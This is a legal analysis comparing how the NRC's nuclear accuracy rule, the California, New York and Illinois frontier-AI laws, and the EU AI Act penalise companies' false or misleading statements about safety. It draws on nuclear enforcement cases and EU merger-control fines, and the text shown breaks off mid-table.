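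The NRC's short public description does not mention a false statement. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026) does not name the plant but describes what is probably the same case, which involved six apparent violations, mediation and a confirmatory order. A senior reactor operator deliberately submitted inaccurate documentation to the company's corrective action programme, which records the plant's problems and tracks repairs. Another operator bypassed steps in a procedure with careless disregard, and a technician failed to check and decontaminate exposed workers properly. The NRC sent notices of violation to two former operators.

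If a company's corrective action programme meets the NRC's standards, the agency normally lets the company handle lesser violations through it, without a formal notice. A false entry in the programme is especially harmful because this arrangement depends on employees recording problems truthfully.

A reasonable argument for settling such cases is that, according to the NRC, mediation typically produces broader improvements than ordinary enforcement, which may only bring a company back into compliance. A reactor company could easily afford a $180,000 fine, while new training, procedures and audits may cost it more and do more to prevent another false record.

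Mediation can also leave the public record incomplete. The discussions are confidential, and the final order may contain no finding that the company violated the accuracy rule. Anyone who searches the NRC's citations for dishonest companies will miss such cases. The NRC can refuse to mediate in particularly egregious cases, but Mistras shows that deliberate falsification does not rule mediation out.

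### Davis-Besse and other large cases

The best-known case of false information in American nuclear regulation concerns Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant run by a FirstEnergy subsidiary. In 2001 the NRC wanted prompt inspections of reactor vessel lids because it was worried about cracks and leaks. The company persuaded the NRC that Davis-Besse could safely keep running until February 2002, partly by describing its earlier inspections of the lid.

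After the shutdown, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the high-pressure water. The company's earlier inspections had been much less thorough than it had led the NRC to believe.

The NRC fined FirstEnergy's subsidiary in 2005 for safety violations as well as false statements. In 2006 the company entered into a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend criminal charges while a company meets agreed conditions. It accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC. News organisations widely reported the fine as $5.45 million and the criminal settlement as $28 million.

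Davis-Besse is close to the policy's description of a Level I violation, because the NRC would very probably have demanded an earlier shutdown if it had known the truth. Hatch and Waterford were far less serious, which explains some of the gap between the penalties. But FirstEnergy paid less for the NRC's fine than for the criminal case, which required evidence that people had knowingly lied.

Subsidiaries of Northeast Utilities, which owned the Millstone plant in Connecticut, also faced criminal charges. In 1999 they pleaded guilty to federal crimes that included making false statements to the NRC about the training of reactor operators. The reported total of $10 million also covered water pollution offences, so this figure too overstates the penalty for the false statements.

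The accuracy rule also applies to government-owned companies. In 2020 the NRC took action against the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over inaccurate information about its Watts Bar plant.

There are too few of these large cases to establish a usual penalty for a serious lie, but they suggest that a dishonest company could lose much more than the NRC's ordinary fines. VEPCO, which nobody accused of lying, paid only $32,500 over North Anna. A company that knowingly deceives the NRC about a dangerous reactor risks prosecution, a long shutdown and possibly the loss of its licence.

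### Undetected falsehoods and the missing comparison

The enforcement record contains only the false statements that somebody discovered. One escalated citation in a year could mean that companies are almost always accurate, or that most false records go unnoticed. Waterford is an example of the second, since staff missed parts of their tours many times before the NRC acted.

The number of violations that the NRC finds depends partly on how much it inspects. During the COVID-19 pandemic it sent fewer people to licensees' sites and inspected smaller samples. Its three regions that handle materials licences recorded 91 lesser violations by materials users in 2020. The total rose to 153 in 2021 and 190 in 2022, as inspections returned to normal. The NRC suggests that reduced inspection may explain the low figure for 2020. These were violations of all kinds, but the number of false records found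 probably depends even more on inspection, because false records hide problems.

In 2024 the NRC's investigators substantiated wilful wrongdoing in 9 cases and did not substantiate it in 41. These numbers don't give the rate of dishonesty, because an unsubstantiated case may involve an innocent person or a guilty one against whom the investigators lacked evidence.

It is even harder to tell whether the accuracy rule makes companies more honest. A good test would compare similar companies with and without the rule, but the rule applies to every company that holds an NRC licence. Comparing the years before and after 1987 would not help much either, because the North Anna decision had already imposed much the same duty. Reactor technology, inspection methods and the NRC's penalties have also changed since 1987.

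The rule may still have a large effect that the enforcement figures would not show. Companies may check their reports more carefully, or correct errors within days, because they know the NRC can punish them for a mistake.

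## What do the US state AI laws forbid developers to say?

California, New York and Illinois prohibit the same false statements in almost the same words. California enacted the wording first, in SB 53, and the other two adopted it, so most of what follows about California applies to all three. The states differ mainly in their penalties.

The California prohibition is in subdivision (e) of Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. It covers any "materially false or misleading statement" by a frontier developer about how it manages catastrophic risk, or about how much of that risk comes from "its frontier models". A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework". The good-faith exception applies to both prohibitions.

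### Statements about catastrophic risk

The first part applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. It covers statements about risk, such as a claim that a model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent, and statements about managing risk, such as a claim that filters block requests for such help or that thieves could not copy the model.

The ban covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance. A company would violate it by inventing an alarming test result to make its model sound powerful.

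Because of the word "its", a developer can make false claims about a competitor's models, or about AI in general, without violating this provision, although those claims may violate other laws.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the ban further. The full Act, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), excludes three kinds of risk from the definition:

- risks from information that is already available in similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind;
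- risks from lawful activity of the federal government;
- harm involving a model and other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it.

A developer that falsely denied that its model repeats dangerous recipes from a public website might therefore have made no statement about catastrophic risk.

A harder problem is that a catastrophic risk under SB 53 must be "foreseeable and material". Suppose a company falsely claims to have tested a model for help with biological weapons, and the model turns out to be far too weak to help anyone. The company's lawyers could argue that the claim was not about a catastrophic risk, because no such risk existed. The Attorney General could reply that testing for a danger is part of managing it, whether or not the danger proves real. The reply seems stronger, partly because courts must interpret SB 53 liberally in line with its purposes.

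### Statements about the company's own framework

The second part of the ban applies only to large developers, because only they must have a frontier AI framework. Subdivision (a) separately requires them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" that framework. A developer can violate either provision without violating the other.

For example, a company might promise in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for biological risks before release. If the company skips the tests and admits this, it has failed to comply with its framework but has told the truth. If it skips them and says they took place, it has both failed to comply and made a false statement. If one outside firm does the tests and the company claims that three did, it has kept its promise but may have made a false statement about how it did so.

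The good-faith exception covers only the ban on false statements. If a contractor tells the company the tests are complete when they are not, the company may be excused for repeating the claim in public. But the company has still released a model without the promised tests, and SB 53 does not set a fault standard for failing to comply with a framework.

It will therefore often be easier to prove that a company breached its framework than that it made a false statement. To prove a breach, the Attorney General has to compare what the company did with what it promised, and does not have to prove what anyone believed. The false-statement charge is more useful when the framework is too vague to breach, or when the company misdescribes the danger itself.

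A developer can also change the promises in its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Until it does, the public may be reading the old version while the company says, truthfully, that it complies with its framework. Whether that statement is misleading probably depends on how much the change matters to the people who hear it.

### What "materially false or misleading" covers

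SB 53 does not define "materially". In other areas of law, such as securities fraud, courts usually ask whether a reasonable person in the audience would consider the information important. That test is harder to apply to safety statements because their various audiences, such as business customers, state officials and parents, may care about different facts.

Whether an error matters can also depend on context. A developer might report that its model scored 12% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge when the true score was 14%. Few readers would care about the difference unless the company's framework requires extra safeguards at 13%, in which case the error conceals that the model has crossed that threshold.

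The word "misleading" extends the ban to literally true statements that give a false impression. The developer in the first section found that its model gave real help towards making a biological weapon in three out of ten trials. If it wrote that the model "gave no useful help in seven trials", the statement would be true, but most readers would draw the wrong conclusion.

The Act does not mention omissions, so an omission violates the ban only if it makes a statement false or misleading. The Act also lets developers redact published documents for reasons such as trade secrecy, if they describe what they removed as far as they safely can. A clearly marked redaction is presumably not misleading by itself.

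SB 53 also does not distinguish facts from opinions. "We believe this model is safe to release" could be false if the company's leaders believe the opposite, and misleading if they believe it but have hidden strong evidence against it.

### Blog posts, interviews and system cards

SB 53's ban applies to any "statement", and the law does not limit that word to official filings or writing. The ban therefore appears to cover blog posts, interviews, social media posts, testimony to lawmakers and sales presentations. The statement does not have to be public, so the ban should also cover the confidential summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services.

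The ban's breadth matters most for *system cards*, the long technical documents that many developers publish with a new model. SB 53 allows a company to put its mandatory transparency report inside a system card, which can then contain both the summaries that the law requires and many pages that the company added by choice. The ban applies to both, so every voluntary safety claim carries some legal risk, and some developers may respond by saying less.

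The Act has no rule on whose statements count as the developer's, so courts would presumably apply the ordinary principles that decide when an employee acts for an employer. A chief executive who discusses a new model on television is plainly speaking for the developer, but a researcher who posts about it from a personal account may not be.

SB 53 also has no general duty to correct a statement that turns out to be wrong. A developer that learns more about a safety incident after reporting it "may file an amended report", but the Act does not require one. If a company discovers a serious error in an old system card and leaves the card online, the Attorney General could argue that the company is making the statement again each day. The company could answer that it made the statement once, honestly, when it published the card. The wording supports either view, but repeating the claim elsewhere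 would clearly count as making a new statement.

An inaccurate system card may also break another rule. SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and the transparency report must summarise the results of the company's risk assessments. The Attorney General could argue that a report with the wrong results does not comply, even if the error was honest, because the good-faith exception applies only to subdivision (e). A developer would object that, on this reading, the exception gives almost no protection for the documents that contain its most important safety claims. This objection has some force because lawmakers added the exception deliberately.

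### The good-faith exception

The exception protects a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The company must meet both conditions. Good faith concerns whether it was honest, and reasonableness concerns whether it had adequate grounds for what it said.

A developer might report that its model failed every test of bioweapons knowledge, when in fact a software bug had marked correct answers as wrong. If the company had checked its scoring in the usual way and seen no sign of a problem, the exception should protect it. If an engineer had warned that the scores looked suspicious and nobody investigated, the company's leaders may have been honest but were probably not reasonable, so the exception would not apply. It would never apply if the company had lied deliberately.

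The ban therefore resembles a negligence standard. The Attorney General doesn't have to prove that the company knew its statement was false. The Act doesn't specify who must prove good faith and reasonableness, although courts often place that burden on the party relying on an exception.

The words "under the circumstances" allow a court to treat different settings differently. An executive who misremembers a figure in a live interview and corrects it the next day has a better excuse than a company that prints the same wrong figure in a system card after weeks of review.

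Reasonableness will be hard to judge where experts disagree about how to test for a danger. One developer might base a reassuring claim on a dozen automated tests, while another spends months working with biologists before making the same claim. A developer's own framework is one standard for judging reasonableness, since a developer that skipped tests its framework called for would struggle to show that its claim was reasonable.

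### How California's wording changed in 2025

The exception was added late. A 16 July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management, with no exception for honest mistakes. The committee's amendments that month extended the ban to statements about a company's compliance with its own safety protocol, which SB 53 later renamed a frontier AI framework.

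On 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the exception among changes that had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The list also included a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The July amendments set different limits depending on whether the company knew about the violation and whether the violation created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The final Act sets one limit for all violations.

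| Violation | Limit in July 2025 | Limit in the final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no such risk | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, no such risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Unknowing, with such a risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with such a risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with such a risk, later times | $10 million | $1 million |

Lawmakers reduced the maximum penalty only for companies that repeatedly and knowingly created serious danger, and raised it tenfold or a hundredfold for less serious violations. A company that lied about its safeguards without putting anyone in danger would have faced at most $100,000 under the July text and can now face up to $1 million. Actual penalties may be much lower, because the final Act ties the amount to the severity of the violation.

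The July text also gave a company 30 days to fix a first violation of the mildest kind before it had to pay anything. The final Act has no such grace period. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to this in September and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They complained that a company could face a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the bill. It argued that without such a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

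The July amendments separately barred outside auditors from knowingly including a material misrepresentation in their reports or omitting a material fact. Lawmakers later dropped this rule along with the audits, but it is some evidence that they knew how to prohibit omissions expressly and chose not to do so for developers.

### New York's two versions

New York's first ban was quite different. Under the original RAISE Act, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a large developer could not "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or regarding documents that the Act required. These included the developer's safety protocol, safety test records and safety incident reports.

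The phrase "or regarding" extended the original ban to statements made about the documents elsewhere. An executive who lied in an interview about what the safety protocol contained would probably have violated the ban, but lying about a model's dangers without referring to any of the documents probably would not have.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then agreed on a compromise that used much of the California text but kept several New York provisions. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed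 pressure from the technology industry.

New York took the false-statement ban, among other provisions, from California. The amended version, *S. 8828*, which Hochul signed in March 2026, repeats both parts of SB 53's ban and its good-faith exception almost word for word.

| | Original RAISE Act | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | All frontier developers, but only large ones for statements about frameworks |
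| Statements | In or about documents the Act required | Any statement about catastrophic risk, its management or the framework |
| Omissions | Expressly prohibited | Not mentioned |
| Fault | Knowledge | No need to prove knowledge, but a good-faith exception |
| Maximum for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for a later violation | $30 million | $3 million |

New York's amended ban covers many more statements than the original, and it includes careless falsehoods. A developer that publishes a wrong safety claim without checking it can now violate the ban, which was not true under the original. Critics could still fairly say that New York weakened its law, because the maximum penalties fell by 90% and the amended penalty section no longer lets the Attorney General ask a court to order a company to stop a violation.

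Removing the word "omissions" probably matters little for published statements, because a summary of ten attempts that left out the three bad ones would usually still be misleading. The change has more effect on unpublished records. Under the original Act, a developer had to keep details of its safety tests, and knowingly leaving bad results out of those records would probably have been a violation in itself.

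The original wording was stricter in one small respect. It applied "materially" only to misleading statements, so a knowing falsehood in a required document was a violation even if it was trivial. The amended text prohibits a false statement only if it is materially false.

### Illinois

Section 10(f) of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the same two prohibitions as California's SB 53 and the same exception. The Daily Herald reported that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, which is modelled on California's and New York's, as part of a push for states to set a national standard in the absence of federal rules.

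The Illinois Act, including its ban on false statements about frameworks, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not have to write, publish and comply with a framework under the Act until 1 January 2028. California already requires large developers to have a framework, and Illinois defines a framework to include any documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk. A company that lies in 2027 about following its California framework could therefore violate the Illinois ban before Illinois requires it to have a framework.

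Illinois also differs in how it treats future federal rules. All three states allow a developer to follow an approved federal law on incident reporting instead of the state's own. In California and New York, this satisfies only the state's incident reporting rules, but in Illinois, a developer that meets the federal law's standards counts as complying with "this Act". Read literally, that wording could also excuse the developer from the ban on false statements, even if the federal law had no similar ban. The federal law would need to require independent audits as well as incident reports, so the question may not arise soon.

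### Penalties and lawsuits

The first part of the ban covers every frontier developer, but all three Acts set penalties only for large frontier developers. A start-up with a very powerful model and $400 million in revenue could break the law by lying about catastrophic risk and owe no penalty under it.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
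| Maximum for a later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| False information in a disclosure statement | No such statement required | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |
| Who can sue for the main penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Private lawsuits over false statements | Neither created nor ruled out | Act creates no right to sue | Act creates no right to sue |

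These are small sums for the companies concerned, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue.

The total could be higher, because the limits apply to each violation and none of the Acts explains how to count them. If a company makes the same false claim in a system card, a blog post and ten interviews, the Attorney General might allege one violation or twelve. It is also unclear whether a "subsequent" violation in New York or Illinois means any second false statement, or only one made after a court has ruled on the first. From January 2027, a single claim on a company's website could violate all three laws, and the maximum penalties for a first violation in each state would add up to $3 million.

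The daily penalty applies to false information in the disclosure statement that a large developer must file with a state agency in New York and Illinois before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. After notice and a hearing, the agency can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that the company fails to correct the false information. The New York provision is in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly's version of the same bill.

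The agency can impose this penalty without going to court, and the good-faith exception does not apply. The text does not require the false information to be material, or the company to have known it was false. A developer could therefore be penalized for an innocent error about its owners but not for one about a biological weapons test. The penalty is modest, though, at $365,000 for a full year. Both agencies can also decide what other information the statement must contain, so it may eventually cover more than names and addresses.

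The New York and Illinois Acts both state that they create no *private right of action*, so individuals and companies cannot sue under them over a violation. Both Acts leave other laws in place. For example, a customer who lost money because of a false safety claim could still sue for fraud.

Whether private plaintiffs can sue over false statements is less certain in California. Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalty. The act lets certain employees sue a developer that retaliates against them for whistleblowing, but it neither creates nor rules out private lawsuits over false statements, and it preserves existing remedies. Private plaintiffs might be able to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. People often use that law to sue over violations of other laws, but they must show that they lost money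 or property as a result.

A developer would argue that lawmakers meant only the Attorney General to enforce the ban on false statements. The plaintiff could answer that the Act reserves only the civil penalty to the Attorney General, and that a private suit would seek a different remedy, such as a refund or a court order to stop making the claim. If courts accepted that answer, the Unfair Competition Law could also apply to the smaller frontier developers that SB 53 prohibits from lying but does not penalise.

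## What does the EU AI Act punish when authorities are given wrong information?

The EU's AI Act punishes wrong answers to official questions but, unlike the American state laws, has no general ban on false safety statements. A developer that falsely tells the European Commission, in reply to a formal request, that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (total sales). Telling a newspaper the same thing would not break the Act's rules on wrong information.

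The Act treats AI *models* separately from AI *systems*, which are products such as chatbots that companies build from models. The maximum fine for a wrong answer depends on who asked the question and whether it was about a model or a system.

### Who asks the question

Article 99(5) covers replies to national authorities and to notified bodies, the organisations that check some high-risk products before they go on sale. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, a company that gives them "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover. For example, Article 99(5) would apply if a company that sells software for ranking job applicants replied to a national authority that it had tested the software for bias against six groups of people, when it had tested for only two.

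Such cases may be uncommon for a while. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment in July 2026 postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, so national authorities have less to ask about.

Article 101(1)(b) applies when providers of general-purpose AI models give the Commission wrong information in response to a request under Article 91. The fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the European Commission's *Article 101* requires that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". American developers are covered too, because the rules apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

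The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 amendment, created a third route to a fine. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) reports that it took effect on 27 July, three days after publication. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot, as well as AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. If a company gives the AI Office wrong information about one of these systems in reply to a request, the lower maximum fines in Article 99(5) apply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c*.

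| | National authority or notified body asks | AI Office asks about a system | Commission asks about a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | Article 99(5) | Articles 75c and 99(5) | Article 101(1)(b) |
| Maximum fine | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Fault | Not specified, but relevant to the decision | Not specified, but relevant to the decision | Intent or negligence |
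| Lower limit for small firms | Yes | Yes | No |
| Applies since | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

A developer with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million for a false answer about its model, but only up to €200 million for one about its chatbot. Some questions could concern either. For instance, a filter that blocks requests for weapons instructions may be part of both the model's safeguards and the chatbot's. The company should still know before it answers which limit applies, because each request must state its legal basis.

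Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, the AI Office can ask about a system by "simple request" or by formal decision. A company does not have to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. An answer to a formal decision must also be complete. A company that answers only two of the five questions in a simple request is therefore probably safe, as long as those answers do not create a false impression. There is some doubt about this, because Article 75c penalises incomplete replies without distinguishing between the two kinds of request.

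A company that gives authorities wrong information through a blameless error has a good argument that it cannot be fined under Article 99(5). Article 99(5) does not mention fault, but the factors authorities must consider when deciding whether to fine a company include whether it acted intentionally or negligently. Data protection law contains a similar list of factors, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the property company Deutsche Wohnen that authorities cannot impose fines under that law without fault.

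### "Whichever is higher"

Each limit consists of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover, and for most companies the higher of the two applies. Under Article 99(5), 1% of turnover exceeds €7.5 million once a company's turnover passes €750 million. Under Article 101, the percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million. The percentage therefore sets the limit for the largest developers.

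For small and medium-sized firms, Article 99 caps the fine at the lower of the two figures instead of the higher. A start-up with €20 million in turnover that misleads a national authority faces a maximum of €200,000 instead of €7.5 million. The July 2026 amendment extended this rule to "small mid-caps", which are too large to count as small or medium-sized but employ fewer than 750 people.

Article 101 has no such reversal. If the same start-up provided a general-purpose model and misled the Commission about it, the maximum fine would be €15 million, which is three quarters of its annual turnover. A fine of that size would be hard to defend in court, because the Commission must keep its fines proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation.

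### From an Article 91 request to a fine

If the developer whose model helped with a biological weapon in three out of ten attempts puts that model on the EU market, the Commission can ask about the tests. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it may request the documents that the Act requires the provider to draw up, and any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies. The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. A scientific panel that advises the AI Office can also ask the Commission to send a request, if it gives good reasons.

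The request must state what information the Commission wants, why, and by when, and must warn the provider about the fines for a wrong answer. The provider must include the three bad results if the Commission asks for every test result, but it can probably leave them out if the Commission asks only for a description of the testing method.

Article 91 requires a provider to supply information only when the Commission asks for it. Other parts of the Act require providers to report some information unprompted. For example, providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a provider separately for breaking those rules.

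A provider might object to questions about an unreleased model. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The objection would be much weaker after release, since earlier test results help show whether the provider assessed the model's risks properly.

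Lawyers may answer on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains "fully responsible" if the answer is wrong. If an outside law firm accidentally omits the three bad results from a table, the Commission can pursue the provider. The provider could argue that it gave the firm the right data and was not negligent itself, but "fully responsible" suggests that the firm's carelessness counts as the provider's own. No court appears to have decided the point.

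If the European Commission suspects that the answer was wrong, it can open proceedings under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which it adopted in July 2026. Before opening proceedings, it can use its other powers, including its power to evaluate the model. It can also order interim measures, such as keeping the model off the market, in urgent cases where it has initial evidence of a violation and there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health.

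The Commission must send its preliminary findings to the provider before it can impose a fine. The provider then has at least 21 days to submit a written response of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. It can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. A few named outside lawyers and experts can normally see the Commission's evidence without redactions, but they may not share it with the provider.

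The provider's defence must itself be correct, complete and not misleading. The Commission can reopen a case that it closed because of false information. The regulation does not set a separate fine for a false defence.

The Commission has five years from the violation to impose a fine. Each new step in its investigation, such as another request for information, restarts this period, but the total cannot normally exceed ten years. The provider can then challenge the fine before the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

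These procedural rules took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission gained the power to fine providers. Article 91 also began to apply on 2 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*, so a wrong answer given informally before then was not a reply to an Article 91 request. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that full enforcement starts only in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025.

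### Misleading the public

A false statement to the public can still lead to a fine for a provider under the AI Act, but only indirectly. The Commission can ask the provider to confirm the statement, and the provider must then correct it or risk a fine for repeating it to the Commission.

AI companies in Europe make many of their public safety statements under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Providers of the most powerful models who sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework and a report on each model, send the full versions to the AI Office, and publish summaries where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. A provider can use the Code to help show that it complies with the Act.

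If a provider publishes a summary that leaves out the three bad results, the AI Office can compare it with the full report. But Article 101 does not list a misleading summary, or any other breach of the Code, as a ground for a fine. The Commission would have to show that the provider had also broken the Act itself, for instance by failing to assess or reduce the danger that the summary concealed. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take the provider's commitments under the Code into account, but the Act does not specify whether they should raise or lower the fine. A provider could therefore cite its commitments as a sign of good intentions, and the Commission could answer that the provider had broken them.

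Whether the Act punishes a false full report is less clear, because the provider sends the report to the AI Office under the Code, without an Article 91 request. Article 101(1)(b) applies to a provider that "failed to comply with a request" under Article 91 "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". Read on its own, the second half could cover any false information the Commission receives, but a narrower reading that covers only replies to requests seems more likely to succeed. Article 91 itself connects the fines for wrong information to requests, and courts are usually reluctant to extend a penalty beyond its clear wording.

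EU merger law also supports the narrower reading. It lists false statements in a company's initial filing and false replies to later questions as separate violations, which shows that EU lawmakers knew how to penalise a false filing expressly. The Commission can avoid the problem by formally requesting the report under Article 91.

The AI Act also leaves consumer protection law in place, as Osborne Clarke's text shows. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices prohibits businesses from misleading consumers in ways likely to affect their buying decisions. A false claim on a subscription page that a chatbot is safe for children could well violate it. A false claim about biological weapons in a long technical report is harder to bring under the directive, because few consumers would choose a chatbot on that basis.

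### Fines for misleading information in merger cases

The AI Act's penalties for wrong information are new, but the Commission has enforced a similar rule in merger control for years. Companies that plan a large merger must notify the Commission, which can approve the merger, block it or require changes. Under the 2004 Merger Regulation, the Commission can fine companies up to 1% of their turnover for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect or misleading information.

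The Commission first used this power against Facebook. When Facebook notified the Commission in 2014 that it was buying the messaging service WhatsApp, it said that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically, and it repeated this in reply to a later question. The Commission approved the deal, and in August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities.

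According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017), the matching had been technically possible in 2014 and Facebook staff had known it. The Commission found two violations, one for each statement, and concluded that Facebook had been "at least negligent". Agence Europe's *Facebook fined €110 million for providing incorrect information when it acquired WhatsApp* reports that the fine was about half the maximum because Facebook had cooperated. Simmons & Simmons' *EU Commission fines Facebook €110m for providing misleading information* (2017) reports that Facebook admitted fault and did not plan to appeal.

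The false statements did not change the outcome, because in 2014 the Commission had also considered the possibility that Facebook could match the accounts and concluded that the merger would still be acceptable. It fined Facebook anyway, because the duty to give correct information applies whether or not the information affects the decision. The AI Act does not require wrong information to be material either, so a provider would probably gain little by arguing that correct information would have led to the same decision.

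In January 2017, General Electric notified the European Commission that it was buying LM Wind Power, which makes turbine blades. It stated that it was not developing any offshore wind turbine more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt model, but it had been offering customers a 12-megawatt turbine since the previous month. One of those customers wrote to the Commission nine days after the notification, and General Electric withdrew its filing and submitted a corrected one. Willkie's *The European Commission Fines General Electric EUR 52 Million* (2019) explains that the approval was sound because the Commission discovered the error before making its decision.

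General Electric called the errors "minor inaccuracies" and argued that the Commission should have asked more questions if it had doubts. In its decision, the European Commission's *Case M.8436* (2019), the Commission replied that the company had the burden of getting its own filing right. It found General Electric negligent for several reasons:

- the form's questions were clear, and the company had answered them in earlier mergers;
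- it had described its competitors' future turbines at length, so it understood what the form was asking;
- the Commission had repeatedly asked about its plans and stressed that they were important;
- its lawyer had signed a declaration that the information was correct, which acknowledged the possible fines.

The last two reasons would often apply to an AI provider, because every Article 91 request must state its purpose and warn of the fines. The first two may be harder to establish. A company knows whether it is selling a 12-megawatt turbine, but it may honestly struggle to say what an expert could do with its model.

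The third case, against the chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich, concerned an omission. Merck wanted to buy the company in 2015 and offered to sell part of Sigma-Aldrich's business to preserve competition. Sigma-Aldrich was working on a project closely linked to that business, called iCap. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Nothing but the truth* reports that the Commission received no information about iCap in the proposal for the sale or in replies to two specific requests.

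The Commission found that Sigma-Aldrich had committed three violations, deliberately or at least negligently, and fined it €7.5 million (*Commission fines Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million for providing misleading information*). It had also pursued Merck, but dropped those allegations after hearings in 2020. According to the Commission's 2017 charges (*Commission alleges Merck and Sigma Aldrich, General Electric and Canon breached* EU merger rules), the omission delayed the transfer of the iCap technology to Honeywell, which bought the business, by almost a year, and Honeywell received it only because a third party had alerted the Commission.

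In all three cases, the Commission learned the truth from someone else's letter or from a public announcement. It may be less likely to find out about AI developers' false statements this way. General Electric had to tell customers about its new turbine to sell it, but no developer has a commercial reason to tell outsiders that its model gave useful help with a biological weapon.

The merger fines also show that an actual fine can be far below the maximum. General Electric had a turnover of about €103 billion in 2018, so the Commission could have fined it about €1 billion, but it chose €52 million, or 5% of that. If the Commission applied the same percentage of the maximum under Article 101, a developer with €20 billion in turnover would be fined about €30 million. If it applied the percentage it used for Facebook, the fine would be about €300 million. Three cases are too few to predict which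 is more likely.

The Commission has pursued similar cases since. In July 2025 it opened an investigation into whether the investment firm KKR had given it incorrect or misleading information about its purchase of NetCo, an Italian telephone network. The same year it fined Eurofield, a French maker of artificial turf, and its former parent company €172,000 over an incomplete reply in an antitrust investigation. Article 101 of the AI Act also lets the Commission fine a company whose answer is accurate but incomplete.

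## How do the AI prohibitions differ from the nuclear duty?

The nuclear rule is stricter than the AI laws in how it treats honest mistakes, internal records and silence. But it is narrower in one respect, because it covers only what a company tells the NRC or must keep on file. A developer that lied to a newspaper about catastrophic risk would violate SB 53, whereas a utility that lied to a newspaper about its backup generators would not violate section 50.9.

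The table compares the five regimes as they will stand on 1 January 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws take effect. The EU column covers the AI Act's rules on wrong information, except where it mentions other powers.

| | Nuclear rule | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience protected | The NRC | Anyone who receives the statement | As in California | As in California | The Commission, national authorities and notified bodies |
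| What triggers the duty | Giving the NRC information, or having to keep a record | Making a statement about catastrophic risk, its management or the company's framework | As in California | As in California | Replying to an official request |
| Omissions | A violation if material | A violation only if they make a statement false or misleading | As in California | As in California | A violation if the reply is incomplete |
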